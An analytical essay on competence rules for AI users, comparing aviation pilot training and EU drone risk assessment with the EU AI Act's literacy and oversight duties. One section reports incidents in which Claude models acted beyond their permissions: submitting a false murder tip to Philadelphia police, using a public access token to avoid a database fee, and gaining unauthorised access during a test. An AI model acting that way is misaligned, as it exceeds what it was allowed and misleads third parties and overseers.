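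The UK CAA's *AMC4 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training* grades pilots from 1 to 5 based on how many of the relevant behaviours they showed, how often, and whether the flight stayed safe. A pilot who gets a 3 showed many of the behaviours regularly, while one who gets a 2 showed some of them occasionally, without the situation becoming unsafe. So a captain might fly a perfect approach after an engine failure and still get a 2 for communication because she told the first officer her plan too late. A 1 means the situation became unsafe, and the pilot can't return to unsupervised flying until further simulator training has fixed the problem. Repeated 2s lead to training tailored to the weakness.

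### Does it work?

The published evidence that this approach makes flying safer is fairly weak. Halldale's *EBT Review Reveals What Really Works in Pilot Training* (2025) reports figures from Salient, a company with 90 airline clients. One airline's check failure rate fell from 3.4% to 0.4% as soon as it introduced the training. Another's runway safety incidents fell by 65–70% within three years.

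The first figure is hard to interpret. Pilots are unlikely to have improved that much so quickly, so a change in what counted as failure seems a likelier cause. One of Salient's customers worried that it was doing something wrong because nobody was failing any more. The drop in runway incidents is more impressive because it concerns real flights, but there was no comparison group, and an airline that overhauls its training may be improving other things too.

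A small Dutch experiment tested how well simulator training carries over to unexpected events. Two groups of ten airline pilots practised handling the same engine and rudder failures. One group knew what would fail in each run, while the other didn't and faced varied details. In a later test that combined these failures in an unexpected way, the second group performed better. The groups did not differ significantly when given a faulty airspeed reading, which neither had practised, though with so few pilots the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The results suggest that varied practice helps people apply principles they have learned to new situations, but they give no sign that it builds a general ability to cope with surprise.

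Grading general competencies is also harder than checking whether a pilot stayed within 100 feet of the right altitude. Halldale's *EATS Data* (2025) describes an analysis of 2,662 ratings by trained instructors, who watched videos of pilots whose correct grades the airline had already decided. When a pilot needed more training, 67.7% of the instructors noticed, including those who named the wrong competency. When a pilot did not need more training, 28.2% thought it was needed.

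Suppose one pilot in ten needs more training. At these rates, an instructor who assessed 100 pilots would flag about 32, of whom only about 7 would need it. The instructor would miss three others who did. A simulator session gives the instructor more information than a video, so the true error rates may be lower.

In *Standardised metrics and methods for instructor concordance assurance*, a 2024 report for the EU's aviation safety agency EASA, Ramsdale, Lintott and colleagues warn that disagreement between instructors over grades 1 and 2 is a safety risk, because these grades decide who may fly and who needs more training. Low grades are rare, so airlines have little data on them. The report recommends inferring how instructors would use the other grades from how they use grades 3 and 4. It also notes that the rules let each airline choose how to measure agreement, subject to the regulator's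 approval. Anyone who wants to grade employees' general skill with AI would need to solve this problem with far less experience of what good performance looks like.

Like off-label prescribing, evidence-based training still shows that a competence test can be based on more than a list of uses, because the syllabus includes behaviours that help with failures nobody has described. But airline pilots all do much the same job, and those in the programme already hold a rating for their aircraft. The nine competencies supplement that detailed knowledge, whereas AI users may do different jobs with tools that change.

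### Drones and the size of the risk

Regulating drones is closer to regulating general-purpose AI, because the same drone can film a wedding, spray a vineyard or deliver blood samples, and operators keep finding new uses. EU Regulation 2019/947 therefore sorts drone flights into three categories mainly by risk, and puts little weight on their purpose.

The "open" category covers low-risk flights, such as flying a light drone below 120 metres and within the pilot's sight. These flights need no prior permission, and an online course and test are enough for many of them. The "certified" category covers the most dangerous flights, including those that carry passengers, and its rules resemble those for ordinary aviation. The "specific" category covers flights with risks between these two. An operator in this category usually describes the planned operation, assesses its risk and applies to the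 national aviation authority for authorisation.

The standard method of assessment is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, which an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS developed. Suppose a company wants to inspect power lines in the countryside with a drone two metres wide that can fly at 30 metres per second. The pilot won't be able to see it for most of the flight. Under version 2.5 of SORA, from 2024, the assessment would go roughly as follows:

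1. The company describes the flight, including the drone, the route, the altitude and the crew's procedures.
2. It looks up the ground risk, meaning the danger to people below. For a drone of this size and speed over land with about 30 people per square kilometre, the ground risk is 4.
3. It subtracts points for safeguards. A parachute of a sufficient standard lowers the ground risk to 3.
4. It determines the air risk, meaning the chance of meeting another aircraft, on a scale from a to d. Low over the countryside, outside controlled airspace, the air risk is b.
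5. It combines both risks in a table that gives a score from I to VI. Ground risk 3 and air risk b give a score of II.
6. It looks up what that score requires of the crew, the drone and the organisation.

The score affects how the company must prove that its crew is competent:

| Operation | Ground risk | Air risk | Score | Proof of crew training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside, no parachute | 4 | b | III | The company has a written syllabus and provides theoretical and practical training |
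| Countryside, with parachute | 3 | b | II | The company declares that the training is adequate and keeps evidence |
| City with 20,000 people per square kilometre, with parachute | 6 | c | V | An independent body approves the syllabus and checks the crew's competence |

Training covers much the same subjects at every level, including air law, weather, human limitations and the drone itself, and it must always suit the operation. As the risk rises, the main change is that the authority becomes less willing to accept the company's own assurance of competence. The parachute example also shows that a technical safeguard can reduce the proof of competence required. Both ideas could be useful for AI, though someone would still have to work out how deployers might apply a procedure like SORA to it.

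Experienced companies can avoid applying for approval of each new operation. An authority that is satisfied with a company's management and ability to assess risks can grant it a light unmanned aircraft system (UAS) operator certificate, which may allow the company to authorise certain operations itself. This is an unusually flexible form of organisational authorisation, because the authority judges how well the company makes decisions about flights it hasn't yet planned.

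The risks SORA covers are easier to measure than those an AI rule would cover. A drone can hurt people mainly by falling on them or hitting another aircraft, so its size, its speed and the number of people nearby are good indicators of the danger. No similar measurements would let a regulator compare an invented court ruling, a biased ranking of job applicants and a leaked medical record on one scale.

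### What carries over to AI

Aviation's competence rules rely on aircraft of the same type behaving alike. Regulators approve a design, and the manufacturer can't make significant changes without going back to them. This process can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

AI assistants lack this stability. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. An employee who had learned in March how far to trust the model's feedback would have trusted it too much in late April. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that continuous learning in robots challenges existing methods of safety testing.

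A deployer can reduce the problem by choosing a fixed version of a model, which many developers offer to business customers. Its trainers can then teach the same version until the developer retires it. But even a fixed version can answer the same question differently on different days, or when the user rewords it slightly. Training for one model is therefore likely to go out of date sooner than a type rating, and to be a less reliable guide to the system's behavior while it is current.

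Practising safely is easier with AI than with aircraft. Airlines need simulators because shutting down an engine on a real flight is dangerous, but a claims handler can practise on the actual assistant with made-up policyholders. Producing a failure on demand is harder with AI. An instructor can make a simulated engine fail at a chosen moment, but can't count on a model to make up a court ruling when the lesson needs one. The instructor can instead save the model's real mistakes and mix them with correct answers. Someone who knows the subject has to prepare these cases, whether that is insurance for claims handlers or programming for the IT department.

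AI has nothing like aviation's system for reporting what goes wrong. European law requires airlines and pilots to report many kinds of dangerous occurrence, including ones that harmed nobody, and NASA has collected confidential reports from American aviation since 1976. Basing pilot training on evidence about what threatens real flights required such records. Most mistakes with AI remain unknown outside the office where they happen, and many go unnoticed even there, because a wrong sentence in a letter doesn't look wrong.

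This could change, since an assistant's software can record every question and answer, much as an aircraft records its flight. But someone would have to check the answers, protect any confidential client information in them, and compare them across companies. After the Ethiopian crash, investigators and regulators could compare satellite data from the two MAX flights, and within three days authorities around the world had grounded the aircraft. If an assistant misread the same flood clause at twenty insurance brokers, nobody would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

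## What must deployers know under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act contains two competence rules for deployers. Article 4 covers almost any AI system used at work, including a general assistant. It requires employers to support their staff's AI literacy but doesn't set a required level. Article 26 covers only high-risk systems. It requires the people who oversee them to be competent, but it doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

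### Two versions of Article 4

From 2 February 2025, Article 4 required developers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and anyone else using AI on their behalf. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this wording on 27 July 2026. Developers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new texts together.

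A company must still consider what its people already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people they will use it on. AI literacy is still defined as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm.

The words "best extent" already made this a duty of effort, so the change is smaller than it looks. An insurance broker that provided a good course probably complied under the old version as well, even if a claims handler learned nothing from it. But the old version also set a target for what staff should know, so an inspector could argue that the broker's staff knew too little and that the broker could reasonably have done more. Now the inspector has to argue that the broker's measures gave no real support or ignored the context. Sending the same one-page leaflet to all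 300 employees might still be a breach, since the personnel department sorts job applications and the claims handlers don't.

The European Commission had proposed going further in November 2025, by removing the general duty on companies and making the Commission and the Member States responsible for fostering literacy. It presented this as an alternative to "enforcing unspecified obligations on operators". Deployers of high-risk systems would have kept their training obligations. The Council, which represents national governments, broadly accepted this approach in its negotiating position. The European Parliament wanted companies to keep a duty, though a softer one.

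The May 2026 deal keeps a duty on companies and adds public support. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European AI Board, made up of Member State representatives, must recommend common objectives. These examples and objectives may eventually make it clearer what an AI-literate employee knows.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the softer wording by citing stakeholders' experience, which suggested that strict obligations would not suit every company. It also refers to data showing an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms, but doesn't identify the data.

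### What employers are supposed to do

The most detailed official explanation of the duty is the European Commission's *AI Literacy* (2025), a set of questions and answers about the original Article 4. It says that a company whose staff use ChatGPT only to translate or write advertisements should still tell them about risks such as hallucination.

More generally, the Commission describes a minimum programme, in which a company should:

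1. give its people a general understanding of what AI is, how it works, which systems the company uses, and their opportunities and dangers;
2. consider whether it develops AI or only uses other companies' systems;
3. consider the risks of those systems and what employees need to know about them;
4. adapt its measures to what people already know, to the sector and purpose of the use, and to those affected.

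Staff don't always need a formal course, but asking them to read the instructions may not be enough. Contractors, like employees, need the skills for their task. Someone with a degree in AI normally counts as literate, though she may still need to learn about the company's tool or the legal risks. Copying a programme from the Commission's public collection of examples doesn't guarantee compliance.

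The fourth step is difficult with a general assistant. The broker would have to describe the purpose of translating letters, interpreting flood clauses and sorting job applications, and repeat the step for each new use. The Commission avoids this problem in its answer about ChatGPT by discussing two narrow uses and naming a risk common to nearly all uses.

That answer is some evidence that training content can be based on how models fail instead of on a list of tasks. A warning about hallucination is useful to both the translator and the claims handler, but it isn't enough for either of them to recognise a hallucination. The translator also needs to know the language, and the claims handler needs to know the policy.

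### The stricter duty for high-risk systems

Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Authority matters because a recruiter who notices that a system marks down mothers can help them only if she is allowed to overrule it. Unlike Article 4, Article 26(2) imposes a duty of result, so the deployer hasn't assigned oversight to a competent person if the recruiter completes her training but still can't interpret the system's scores.

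What competence is necessary depends largely on Article 14, which tells developers what their systems must enable an overseer to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system safely

Article 13 requires the developer to provide instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, the known circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow the instructions.

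If the broker buys a system made to rank applicants for office jobs, and the developer warns in the instructions that it underrates people with foreign qualifications, a trainer could build a course around that warning. An examiner could mix wrongly ranked applications with correctly ranked ones and count how many of the errors the recruiter catches. The trainer and examiner could do this because the developer stated a purpose and tested the system for it, as the maker of the eye-screening program IDx-DR did.

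Even so, the deployer decides who is competent, because Article 26 doesn't create a licence, a syllabus or an examiner. An authority may disagree later. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, probably including the broker, the limit is whichever is lower.

The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for uses such as policing and border control.

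Article 14's wording on automation bias is also weaker than it could be, because it is about awareness. An overseer can start the day fully aware of the bias and still be approving every ranking by the end of it.

None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III to the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The EU postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027 because the technical standards and national arrangements were late.

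Many existing systems will remain exempt for longer. Under Article 111, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the high-risk rules will cover a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The broker could therefore buy a recruitment system in the summer of 2027 and never be required by Article 26 to have a competent person oversee its use on applicants.

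The list of high-risk uses also omits some uses that can hurt people. It includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance, but not telling a family whether their policy covers flood damage. The family could lose their home because of a wrong answer, and Article 4 is the only competence rule in the Act that covers the claims handler who gives it.

### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

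Under Article 25, the broker can become a developer if it gives its general assistant a high-risk purpose. It would then need, among other things, a risk management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and an entry in an EU database. This is a lot of work for a company that only wanted to narrow down applications.

The original developer must normally help by providing technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It doesn't have to if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

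This exception is awkward because a deployer is most likely to take on the developer's duties when it has the least information about the model. A broker that uses the assistant for recruitment takes on those duties if the developer clearly ruled out that use, and it then has no right to the developer's help. Otherwise, the system's intended purpose may already include recruitment under the Commission's draft guidelines, in which case the broker has modified nothing and remains a deployer.

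The arrangement makes sense as a deterrent because it gives the broker a good reason to rank applicants with a system made for that purpose. But it deters only people who know about it, and a recruiter who pastes in 80 applications and asks for the best ten probably doesn't know that this could change the assistant's legal purpose. Article 25 doesn't specify whether one such request is enough or whether the company must do so regularly.

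Recognising a high-risk use is therefore one of the most valuable things an Article 4 course could teach. Annex III already lists the sensitive uses, so the trainer doesn't need to predict everything the broker's staff will do with the assistant. Staff also need to know whom to ask before going ahead with a listed use.

### Who enforces Article 4, and can a breach lead to a fine?

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4 against ordinary deployers, and whether they can impose a fine depends on national law. Compliance advice websites often give a different answer. SAIG puts breaches in the tier of fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, while Annexa gives €7.5 million or 1.5%.

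The Act supports neither figure. Article 99(4) creates the €15 million tier and lists the obligations it covers. For deployers, these are the high-risk duties in Article 26 and the transparency duties in Article 50, such as labelling deepfakes. Article 4 isn't on the list, and none of the Act's tiers has a limit of 1.5%.

However, Article 99(1) requires Member States to set penalties for any infringement of the Act. These may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures, so the same breach could bring a fine in one country and a warning in another. The European Commission confirms that national authorities could penalise breaches of Article 4 on this basis from August 2026, when enforcement begins. It considers a penalty more likely if there is proof that poor training or guidance led to an incident.

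The 2026 amendment created an exception for some developers. The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can impose fines from the €15 million tier for breaches of any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99(4). On a plain reading, a company that makes both a chatbot and the model behind it could face such a fine for neglecting its own staff's AI literacy. The broker that uses the chatbot could not be fined this way, because the power covers deployers only if they are also the developer or belong to the same group of companies.

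A harmed policyholder may also be able to sue under national law, though the Act creates no right to compensation. A lack of staff training could help show that the broker was careless. The broker would probably reply that Article 4 no longer requires its staff to reach any particular level of AI literacy.

### Three tiers and no certificate

The original duty never defined a "sufficient" level, and the amendment removed the word without replacing it. The framework by Velasco and colleagues, which the European think tank interface published in August 2026, tries to fill the gap. Its three tiers are cumulative, and at the broker they would look roughly like this:

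| Tier | Who at the broker | What they should understand | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (L0) | Everyone, including contractors | What AI is, which systems the firm uses, and general risks such as false output, bias and data leaks | A record of awareness training or similar measures |
| Operational (L1) | Claims handlers whose job requires the assistant | How it fails, how to verify its output, when to escalate, and relevant legal duties | Training records for the system, with written reasons linking the training to roles and risks |
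| Oversight (L2) | Recruiters who operate or oversee a high-risk ranking system | How to detect malfunction and bias in that system, and when to override it | A documented competence assessment, repeated yearly or when the system changes |

A chatbot user moves from the baseline tier to the operational tier when the chatbot becomes integral to her job. But a recruiter can move from an operational use to a high-risk one with a single prompt. Velasco and colleagues recommend a review when systems or roles change, but the recruiter's system and role have both stayed the same.

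Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or corporate, achieves what Article 4 requires. They suggest three reasons: employers mostly train people to be productive, while the law is about whether they understand how AI fails; nobody accredits the courses; and researchers lack good tests. A 2024 review by Lintner, which they cite, found that the validated tests were designed for students and the general population, and that few had been through more than basic validity checks.

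The course market illustrates the second problem. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* advertises a certificate that takes roughly 90 minutes and costs from €9.90 per employee. At that price, the broker could certify all 300 employees for just under €3,000. It would have dated, verifiable records but little idea whether a claims handler would notice an exclusion the assistant had made up.

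The lack of evidence doesn't show that training fails. Evidence was almost bound to be lacking under the original Article 4, because no study could show that a programme reached an undefined level of literacy. The new version is easier to test. An ordinary trial could measure whether a programme makes people better at catching a model's errors, and a programme that does so plausibly supports the development of literacy.

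Velasco and colleagues therefore want governments to commission a validated test before anyone introduces certificates. Their brief also describes a different approach in the United Kingdom, where people who complete free courses assessed against a national benchmark earn a government-backed digital badge. The benchmark sets a minimum standard for course content, which the EU market lacks, but a badge for finishing a course is still weak evidence that someone has learned from it.

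### The case for a firmer duty

A firmer Article 4 would matter most for uses outside the high-risk list. Article 4 is the Act's only general competence rule in operation until December 2027, and after that it will still be the only one for most of what the broker's staff do with their assistant. According to a Commission survey cited by Velasco and colleagues, nearly a quarter of European workers already use AI for work tasks.

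Employers also have too little reason to train people to catch errors. Velasco and colleagues point out that mistakes can bring liability and damage a company's reputation well before a regulator steps in. These risks depend on someone noticing the mistake, and an applicant whom the assistant ranked fortieth because of her surname will probably never find out. The broker then benefits from a faster shortlist while the applicant is harmed by the error.

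The argument that the old duty burdened small firms is not very convincing, because the duty required only a company's best efforts, adjusted to its staff and its uses. A five-person firm with one chatbot could probably have complied with an hour's discussion and a note in a file. Much of the burden may have come from not knowing what was enough, and the new wording is hardly clearer. Making the duty more precise might have helped small firms more than weakening it.

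In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities made a related objection to the Commission's proposal, arguing in a joint opinion that public efforts to promote AI literacy should complement the duty on companies, not replace it. The final text formally follows this advice but requires less of companies than the authorities wanted.

The main objection to a firmer duty is that nobody can measure AI literacy well, so a stricter rule would mostly lead companies to buy more €9.90 certificates. This is a good reason not to require a level of literacy, but a weaker reason not to require particular content. The law could require a deployer to tell every user how the tool is known to fail, which uses the company forbids, and when a colleague must check the output. The deployer would also have to update this information when the developer replaces the model. An inspector could test compliance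 by questioning ten employees. Their answers would show whether the deployer had told them what to check, but not whether they check it when busy.

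## Can anyone list what a general-purpose model will be used for?

Nobody can write a complete list of what people will do with a general-purpose model. Nobody can do that for a spreadsheet either, and employers still manage to teach spreadsheets. Whether the missing list matters for a competence test depends on why it is missing. People give four explanations, often without separating them:

- No list could ever be complete.
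- Someone could list kinds of use, but not individual cases.
- The deployer could list its staff's uses, but doesn't find out about them.
- The developer could list the uses, but avoids doing so to escape legal duties.

Any list of a general-purpose model's uses will always be incomplete, but that rules out only a test that has to cover every use. The other explanations are claims about users, employers and developers, and there is evidence on all of them.

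### What people ask chatbots to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both studied their own records of how people use ChatGPT and Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort more than a million conversations into 24 categories, so that no human had to read them. Practical guidance, looking for information, and writing together made up nearly 80% of use. Writing accounted for 40% of the messages about work. In about two thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they had supplied.

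At this level of detail the list is short. But the sample came only from consumer accounts, so it left out people like the broker's claims handler, who uses an account her employer pays for. Over 70% of the messages had nothing to do with work.

The Economic Index, which Anthropic last updated in June 2026, divides use much more finely. A model matches conversations with Claude to tasks in a US Department of Labor database, which describes the work of hundreds of occupations. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from November 2025 and found more than 3,000 different tasks. The ten most common made up 24% of the conversations. The other tasks each averaged about one conversation in 4,000.

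Three broad kinds of use cover most of what people do with ChatGPT, while ten specific tasks cover less than a quarter of what they do with Claude. The two products have somewhat different users, but most of the gap comes from how finely the researchers divided the uses. Broad kinds of use can be listed, but the list becomes unmanageably long as it approaches individual cases.

Even 3,000 tasks is probably an underestimate. The Department of Labor wrote its list to describe jobs, so the model has to classify a new kind of use under the closest task on the list. Anthropic also leaves out very rare tasks to protect users' privacy, and a trainer is least likely to think of those.

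The mix of uses also changes with the calendar. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026), a Chinese news article about the index's sixth edition, reports that personal use rises from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before American tax returns were due, people asked about tax eight times as often as on an average day in May. A training syllabus based on May's records would have given tax very little time. The broker's questions about flood clauses presumably peak after a flood, when the staff are busiest and a wrong answer does the most harm.

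The list is shorter for a single occupation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions in Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An exam for scientists could therefore cover a good part of their use by testing data analysis alone. However, the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. A syllabus based only on frequency of use would neglect these activities.

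None of these figures measures how much harm a wrong answer would do, which is what an examiner most needs to know. The broker would have to sort its own uses of the model by their consequences, which requires knowing what those uses are.

### What employers don't find out

Surveys suggest that many employers don't know what their staff use AI for. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden their use of it and presented its work as their own. Almost half said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, for instance by putting company information into a public chatbot.

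Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 Work Trend Index, a survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, had similar results. Of those who used AI at work, 78% brought their own tools. About half were reluctant to admit that they used AI for their most important tasks, and about half worried that using it for those tasks made them look replaceable.

Both surveys are getting old, and fewer people may need to bring their own assistant now that more employers provide one. Microsoft also sells AI to employers, who are more likely to buy it if they worry about what their staff are using instead. On the other hand, people who hide their AI use from their managers may not admit it to pollsters either.

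If the reluctance is real, a list based on employees' own reports would be weakest for the uses an examiner most needs to test them on. Suppose the broker emails its 300 employees to ask what they do with AI. The claims handler will happily mention translation. She may not mention that the assistant also tells her whether a burst pipe counts as a flood, because the firm pays her to interpret policies.

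The broker could also learn how its staff use the assistant it pays for from their prompts. Business software can usually keep a record of prompts, and the broker could have a model sort them into categories, as OpenAI did. European data protection and employment law limit how closely a firm may watch its staff, but weekly totals by category intrude much less than a manager reading the prompts. The deployer's ignorance about this assistant is therefore partly a choice, though it doesn't have the same choice about chatbots on employees' own phones.

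Checking everything by hand becomes impossible once staff use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic uses far more AI than an insurance broker, but other firms will face the same problem as they adopt agents.

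Some uses also don't exist yet when the deployer signs the contract. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. An employer can't list a use that depends on a job it hasn't created, so any list needs a procedure for adding to it.

### What Anthropic didn't foresee

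A deployer who knows what an agent will be used for may still not know what it will do. Developers have the same difficulty when they test their own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done.

In one test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't bar it from submitting forms. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip saying it recalled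 seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page didn't describe the killer.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police, who hadn't noticed it, on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

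In other cases, a model worked around an obstacle. Claude Mythos 5, for example, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic considered the real-world impact of all the cases minimal.

An earlier incident took even longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had configured the test wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents but missed this one because the search had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic had held the record of the incident for seven months when staff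 came across that set in August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

The police tip is good evidence that a list of forbidden actions will have gaps. Anthropic's list was sensible, but it left out submitting a form, an ordinary action that was harmful only because of the page the model was on. The case is weaker evidence about whether deployers can list their uses, because Anthropic had deliberately let the model choose its own tasks, which the broker has no reason to do, and because an assistant that only answers questions can't submit a form.

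But a narrow purpose doesn't make an agent predictable either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office. Claude had a clear purpose, which was to stock what people wanted, set prices and make a profit. It sold metal cubes below cost and at one point offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Some months later, improved models did much better in Anthropic's offices, but when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

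Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on the unstated assumptions that someone can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Neither assumption fits the vending machine, even though its use was listed from the start. For agents, a deployer may do better to list what the system can reach, such as a mailbox or a payment card, because that list is short and the deployer controls it.

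### Do developers keep the purpose vague?

Developers have a motive to be vague about a model's intended purpose, because the AI Act's strictest duties for AI systems depend on it. Yet their own studies show that they know a great deal about how people use their models, and they can name the sensitive uses when they want to. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, for example, listed insurance underwriting, claims processing and coverage decisions among its high-risk fields. The policy required a qualified professional to review output in these fields before it reached consumers.

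A motive doesn't prove that developers are avoiding their duties, though. A company selling a general-purpose model also has a commercial reason to describe it that way, and the description is accurate if nobody trained the model for a particular task. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the legal advantage influences the description.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would largely remove that advantage. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, if a developer presents a system as broadly applicable, the system's purpose includes high-risk uses unless the developer excludes them. The limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the developer's materials, from the technical documentation to the advertisements. The developer makes the assessment itself, under the supervision of the national market surveillance authority. Smith (2026) notes in *A general intended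 purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that this contradicts what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants.

Under the draft, an assistant could count as high-risk if its developer is vague about its uses. To avoid this, the developer would have to list the uses it excludes, which it could mostly copy from Annex III of the Act. Placing conditions on a use wouldn't be enough. A policy that allows a firm to rank job applicants as long as a human reviews the ranking doesn't exclude recruitment, so the assistant would probably still count as high-risk.

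Such exclusions would be useful to the broker's trainer but incomplete. The personnel department would learn from them not to rank applicants with the assistant, but they wouldn't help the claims handler with flood clauses, which Annex III doesn't mention.

Lawyers disagree about whether the developer should define the purpose at all. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that the user defines it, because the user decides what to do with a tool like ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. A user who chooses a high-risk use may take on the developer's duties under Article 25. The firm thinks the Commission's draft largely confirms this view but concedes that paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems, which developers may find hard to rebut.

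DLA Piper is right that only the user knows what the model is about to be used for. For example, only the broker's recruiter knows that she is about to paste in 80 applications. But the argument is weaker as a reading of the law, because the Act defines intended purpose by the developer's own materials, whatever the user has in mind.

The dispute is still open. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, and took comments until 23 July so it could revise the text before adopting it. It is also preparing guidelines on Article 25, which may settle when a deployer has changed a system's purpose.

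### Sorting the uses once someone knows them

A deployer with a good list of uses still has to decide which ones require more competence. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit organisation, tried to classify 106 business uses of AI under the draft AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but couldn't clearly classify about 40%. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety.

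The institute knew what each of these systems was for, so the legal categories caused the difficulty. The exercise can't show how many uses would be unclear today, because legislators changed the text before adopting it and the Commission has since drafted its examples. But it does show that even specialists may be able to write down a system's use without knowing its legal risk.

In the Commission's recruitment examples, as DLA Piper summarises them, a tool is typically high-risk if it filters, scores or ranks candidates and so materially influences the decision. It may not be high-risk if it only standardises CV formats, detects duplicates or plans interviews. A company can't avoid the rules by dividing the work between several tools that together shape the outcome.

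This distinction is easy to apply to software that does only one of these things. With a general assistant, the recruiter can move from one to the other in a single conversation. She asks it to put 80 CVs into a table, which is preparation, and then asks which candidates stand out. "Recruitment" is too broad an entry for the broker's list because it covers both requests. But nobody has to list every prompt, because the recruiter can learn the difference between arranging information about people and judging them.

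Wang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation because their uses vary so much. Task-specific systems for hiring, lending and housing all help someone make decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, and legislators can write one set of rules for them. The uses of a general-purpose model have no such common function. The researchers think a rule aimed at the model can rely on little except technical properties, such as the amount of computing power it uses, which are often poor indicators of harm. They recommend regulating uses and their effects instead.

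For competence rules, this advice would mean testing recruiters on using AI in recruitment and claims handlers on using it for claims, instead of giving everyone with an account a general test. That is sensible where the uses are known and the stakes are high, but someone has to find out what the uses are, and employees are often unwilling to say.

Wang and colleagues also underrate what the uses have in common. A model can invent a court ruling, an exclusion in a flood policy or a line in an applicant's CV, and each invention will read as smoothly as the truth. The damage differs, but all three users need to notice the error.

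## Is there a general skill of using these models, and can training produce it?

If one skill serves every use of a general-purpose model, an examiner can test it on a few tasks. A driving licence likewise doesn't list journeys, because the skill a learner shows in one town carries over to motorways and mountain passes. This is the best reply to the objection that a competence test needs a list of uses. Noticing errors is an obvious candidate for such a skill, since everyone at the broker needs to do it.

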